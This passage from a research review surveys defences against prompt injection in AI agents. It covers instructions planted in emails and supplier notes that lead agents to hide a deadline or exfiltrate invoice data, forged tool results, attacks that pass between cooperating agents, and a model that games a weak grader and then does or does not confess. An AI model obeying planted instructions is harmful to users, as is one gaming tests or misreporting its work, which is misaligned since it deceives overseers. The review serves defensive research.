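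Researchers could run a direct test by giving people an assistant for a realistic inbox and planting an instruction in some of the messages. One group would see only the final reply, another would also see a list of the assistant's actions, and a third would see the full trace. The researchers would record who noticed the change to the deadline email and how long it took them. They would also need inboxes with no planted instructions to measure how often people raise false alarms.

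## Tests of designs that bring retrieved content to the supervisor's attention

Supervisors miss a great deal even when the full trace is on the screen, so several research teams have tried to draw their attention to the important parts. Some use a model to write a better account of the agent's work. Others use ordinary software to track where each piece of text came from and interrupt the user only when it matters. Few of the tests involved both planted instructions and real people.

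### Better final replies

Jiang and colleagues found that 54% of agents' replies were unusable, and they also looked for ways to improve them. Their agents worked on research and business projects for a scripted requester, who sent 15 messages over three sessions. A reply was unusable if it was in the wrong language, did not answer the request or contained an information gap, meaning an expression the requester could not interpret from what they had seen.

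Of the 258 failed replies, 222 contained at least one gap. About 46% of the failed replies referred to material the requester had never seen. For example, one cited a paper as "R07", its number in an index that only the agent had searched. About 42% used labels the agent had made up, more than half of which first appeared in its own notes, memory or tool calls. Failure rates ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. The failure rate was 70% after three or more rounds of tool calls, compared with 40% after one or two.

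At 256 points in these projects, the researchers had the models write the reply again under six conditions.

| What the model received | Replies that failed | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 52% | 1.41 |
| A notice of what the user had and had not seen | 50% | 1.34 |
| The notice and a list of what the reply must contain | 43% | 1.07 |
| A new conversation with the record of the work | 47% | 1.37 |
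| A new conversation with a list of the results | 49% | 1.45 |
| A new conversation with the record, the notice and the list of required contents | 42% | 1.16 |

The notice told the models that the user had seen only their own messages and the agent's earlier replies, not the agent's tool calls, outputs or notes, but it made no measurable difference. The models did better when they were also specifically required to answer the latest message first, state what was done, the result and the next step, explain where to check the evidence, and define any unfamiliar name. Starting a new conversation as well added no measurable benefit.

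Having a second model rewrite the finished reply worked better still, cutting the failure rate to 36%. Five people who judged a sample of replies without knowing which were rewrites also saw a clear improvement. But the second model needs the record of the work, so a passage planted in an email would reach it too.

The requirement to state what was done might prompt the mail assistant to mention that it had changed the deadline email's status. However, the study contained no planted instructions, and the requirements do not oblige the agent to report instructions it found in retrieved content.

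### Links from claims to evidence

A user who knows where to check the evidence still has to find it. Software can make this easier by giving every tool result an identifier, recording which results went into each later file or message, and attaching to each claim the identifiers of the results behind it. The user could then click on a claim about an urgent email and see the email.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, applied this idea to approval requests. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless. The researchers' screen shows the user's original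 restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and the fact that the file was built from raw invoice rows, with links to the recorded events. The user then decides whether sending the file breaks the restriction.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
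|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Full log in time order, with the user's restriction | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts with a linked statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the facts. The linked statement may have reduced harmful approvals further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either interface. They might do worse in everyday use, where harmful requests are rare and people get used to clicking "approve".

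The statement came from a record of events that did not include the agent's own account. This avoids a weakness of the checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, which repeated the agent's false claims. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, the monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alerts on 120 harmless cases. When parts of the record were missing, its detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 64%. Nobody has yet tested whether users would notice an incorrect statement.

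The monitor could also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small models, this reduced runs with a harmful action from 110 of 240 to 13, while harmless tasks completed fell from 214 to 206. People may therefore be more useful for deciding cases the software can't than for checking every request.

The reliability of links depends on the method that creates them. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares each tool argument with values the agent has already encountered, just before the tool runs. The software had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and reduced task performance by at most three points. It can recognise a protected value in several standard encodings but may miss one that the model has paraphrased or translated. *AGATE* (2026) also identifies rewritten arguments as a problem for content-based checks, and adds legitimate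 reuse of the same text as another.

An attacker can also forge the evidence a monitor relies on. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes planted messages made to look like tool results, which a poorly designed monitor would accept as the source of a value. It proposes trusting a value only if it was returned by a lookup that the agent actually made. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the tool that returns the value.

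Links have a more basic limitation for the mail assistant, because its summary doesn't mention the contract deadline and so has nothing to attach a link to. A product could list the messages the summary doesn't refer to, but the deadline email would then appear among all the others that the assistant had good reason to leave out.

### Asking the model to report on itself

Agents can often answer questions about events they left out of their reports, but users don't know what to ask. OpenAI's "confessions" method prompts the model automatically. After its normal answer, the model writes a report that lists the objectives it was supposed to meet, assesses whether it met each one, and describes any uncertainties or conflicts.

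Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that training rewards this report only for honesty and does not penalise the original answer for anything the model admits. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, training on the test results alone would favour cheating. But a model that has cheated can easily show how, and a grader can easily verify a specific admission, so honesty should be the simplest way to earn the reward for the report.

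One experiment supports this reasoning. A model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a grader that was bad at counting assessed the result. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader became worse at detecting failures as training continued. The same weak grader assessed the confessions, yet the confessions became nearly 100% accurate.

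OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

Confessions are less reliable when the model breaks an instruction because it is confused. This could well be true of a mail assistant that mistook the planted passage for a legitimate request, since it would have no misconduct to admit. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the form's questions honestly without revealing a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

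They also compared confessions with the model's written reasoning by testing whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which is similar to testing whether an email influenced an action. In many of these tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the reasoning, although confessions improved the results in some cases. One advantage of confessions is that they can work for models that produce no written reasoning.

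Other attempts to get honest answers from models have produced mixed results. Anthropic found that simple prompting and fine-tuning worked better than more complicated techniques, such as steering the model towards honesty, but it could not say whether they were strong enough for practical use.

### Tracking untrusted content

Information-flow tracking doesn't depend on the model's honesty or on its ability to recognise an attack. The surrounding software labels each piece of content according to how far it can be trusted, and the label stays with anything derived from that content. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES on this principle. With the mail assistant, it could work as follows:

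1. The software labels the user's request as trusted and the text of every email as untrusted.
2. It stores the emails' text in variables. The main model, which decides what to do, sees only the names of the variables.
3. To find the urgent messages, the main model passes the variables to a second model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, also labelled untrusted.
4. The main model refers to this variable in its reply, and the software inserts the text for the user.
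5. If the main model opens a variable and reads it, the software treats all of its later decisions as untrusted.
6. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels. It allows a consequential call, such as changing an email's status, only if untrusted text played no part in the decision.

When the software combines two pieces of content, x and y, it gives the result the stricter of their labels:

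label(result) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

Content that combines trusted and untrusted data is labeled untrusted. A similar rule covers secrecy. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both.

FIDES protects the mailbox far better than it protects the summary. The planted passage could no longer make the main model mark the deadline email as read, because the main model would either never see the passage or lose permission to make the change. But the second model would still read the passage and could leave the deadline out of its list. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the second model write an empty summary. FIDES does not check replies to the user by default, and requiring those replies to contain only trusted text would rule out any summary of untrusted emails.

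In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding text in variables reduced the number to 21, and adding the label checks reduced it to zero. Task completion also fell substantially, especially in banking, where the rate dropped from 98.8% for the ordinary agent to 52.5% for FIDES with checks. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are designed to prevent.

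CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is stricter. The main model writes a complete program of tool calls before it receives any retrieved content. The content can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new step.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that this protection can fail when several agents work together. The researchers asked a group of agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Each agent used CaMeL, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the data to both Julie and the attacker. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate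 channels and preserves the labels between agents.

Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Two older models account for most of the 12.9%, and the rate without CaMeL was only 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. But the attacks came from an existing benchmark, and attackers who adapt their methods have done better against recent models.

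On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Stronger models seem to lose less performance under the restrictions, though a 13-point loss would still be hard to accept in many products.

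### Asking the user only when the labels require it

When a call fails the label check, the software can ask the user instead of blocking it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how many questions this would take. The paper's agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the main model the rules, so that it can plan to avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. The table gives the results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, averaged over five runs.

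| Agent | User decisions needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Tasks completed with unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Label checks alone | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of content rather than approve each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user answers one question instead of ten. But vouching also gives the email's contents the same authority as the user's own request. A user who vouched for an email without noticing an attacker's instructions in white text would give those instructions that authority too.

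The researchers assumed that users would reject every harmful request. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gives good reason to doubt this. They left the design of the questions to future work but suggested showing where the data came from. For the mail assistant, a useful question would name the deadline email and the marketing email that came before the request to change its status. A question that mentioned only "untrusted content" would apply to almost anything in an inbox.

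With GPT-4o, the average computing cost of an office task was about 1.0 cent with label checks alone, 1.7 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also describes the delays as a problem for agents that need to respond quickly.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) uses a simulation to estimate the benefit of human review for actions that are normally permitted but could carry an attacker's message, such as a report with false contents. Reviewing these actions when untrusted data had influenced them cut successful attacks from 23.1% to 8.7%. It required 0.57 human decisions per harmless task and lowered task completion by 0.8%. The reviewer was simulated, so the benefit in practice depends on how well real people would spot a false report.

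### When the agent ignores an instruction

Label checks alert the user only when the agent tries to act. If the assistant reads the marketing email and ignores the planted passage, the user may have nothing to approve and may never learn that somebody tried to manipulate the assistant.

Vendors' published rules are clearer about which instructions agents should follow than about whether agents should tell users about malicious ones. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives the most authority to instructions from the system, followed by those from the developer, the user and finally tools. OpenAI trains its models to follow this order, which requires them to ignore malicious instructions in tool output. In its advice to users, OpenAI says its defences are meant to keep the agent on the intended task even while someone is trying to mislead it. An agent could do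 this with or without mentioning the attempt.

Anthropic addressed disclosure more directly when it discussed Opus 4.5's omission of invented news. But it approved of silence in only some cases, so developers still have to decide which injections their users should hear about. Under OpenAI's order of authority, a developer could decide this for a particular product by instructing the agent to report injections.

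The best reason to tell the user about an instruction the agent ignored is that it is evidence about the source. Someone choosing a water filter would probably trust a review less after learning that its page contained a hidden instruction to recommend one brand. A warning also lets the user delete a hostile email, and could help the security team find other copies if the attacker sent the same message to a whole company.

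Warnings can also do harm. A research report that mentioned every prank or attempt to keep bots away would be tiresome to read. Quoting the hostile text gives it another chance to work, for example if a subagent includes it in a summary for the main agent. The quoted text might also persuade the user. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. A safer warning would name the source and briefly describe the instruction's purpose without quoting it.

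### How many warnings would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when hostile content is rare. Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 items, of which 10 contain a hostile instruction. The detector catches 95% of the hostile items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are true = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 999.9) ≈ 0.9%

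Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. An assistant that read 100 items a day would take almost three years to get through 100,000. Its user would see about one false alarm every day and a real one every three and a half months, and by then would probably have stopped reading the alarms. At 20 seconds per alarm, a security team could check all the alarms from the 100,000 items in under six hours.

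The problem is worse on the public web, where *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found injections on about eight pages in a million. At that rate, 100,000 pages would contain 0.8 injections on average, and the detector would still raise about 1,000 false alarms.

Catching more attacks would hardly help, because a detector that caught every one would add only half a true alarm on average. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector wrongly flagged only one harmless item in 10,000, there would be about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be real. Checking the flagged items with a second detector that had the original's error rates could achieve almost the same result, provided the two made their mistakes independently. In practice, both might wrongly flag the same harmless items, such as a newsletter about prompt injection.

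A product could also warn the user only when a flagged item came before a consequential action. If one in 50 harmless flagged items came before such an action, false alarms would fall from 1,000 to 20. The product would not tell the user about instructions the agent had ignored, but it could still send those to the security team.
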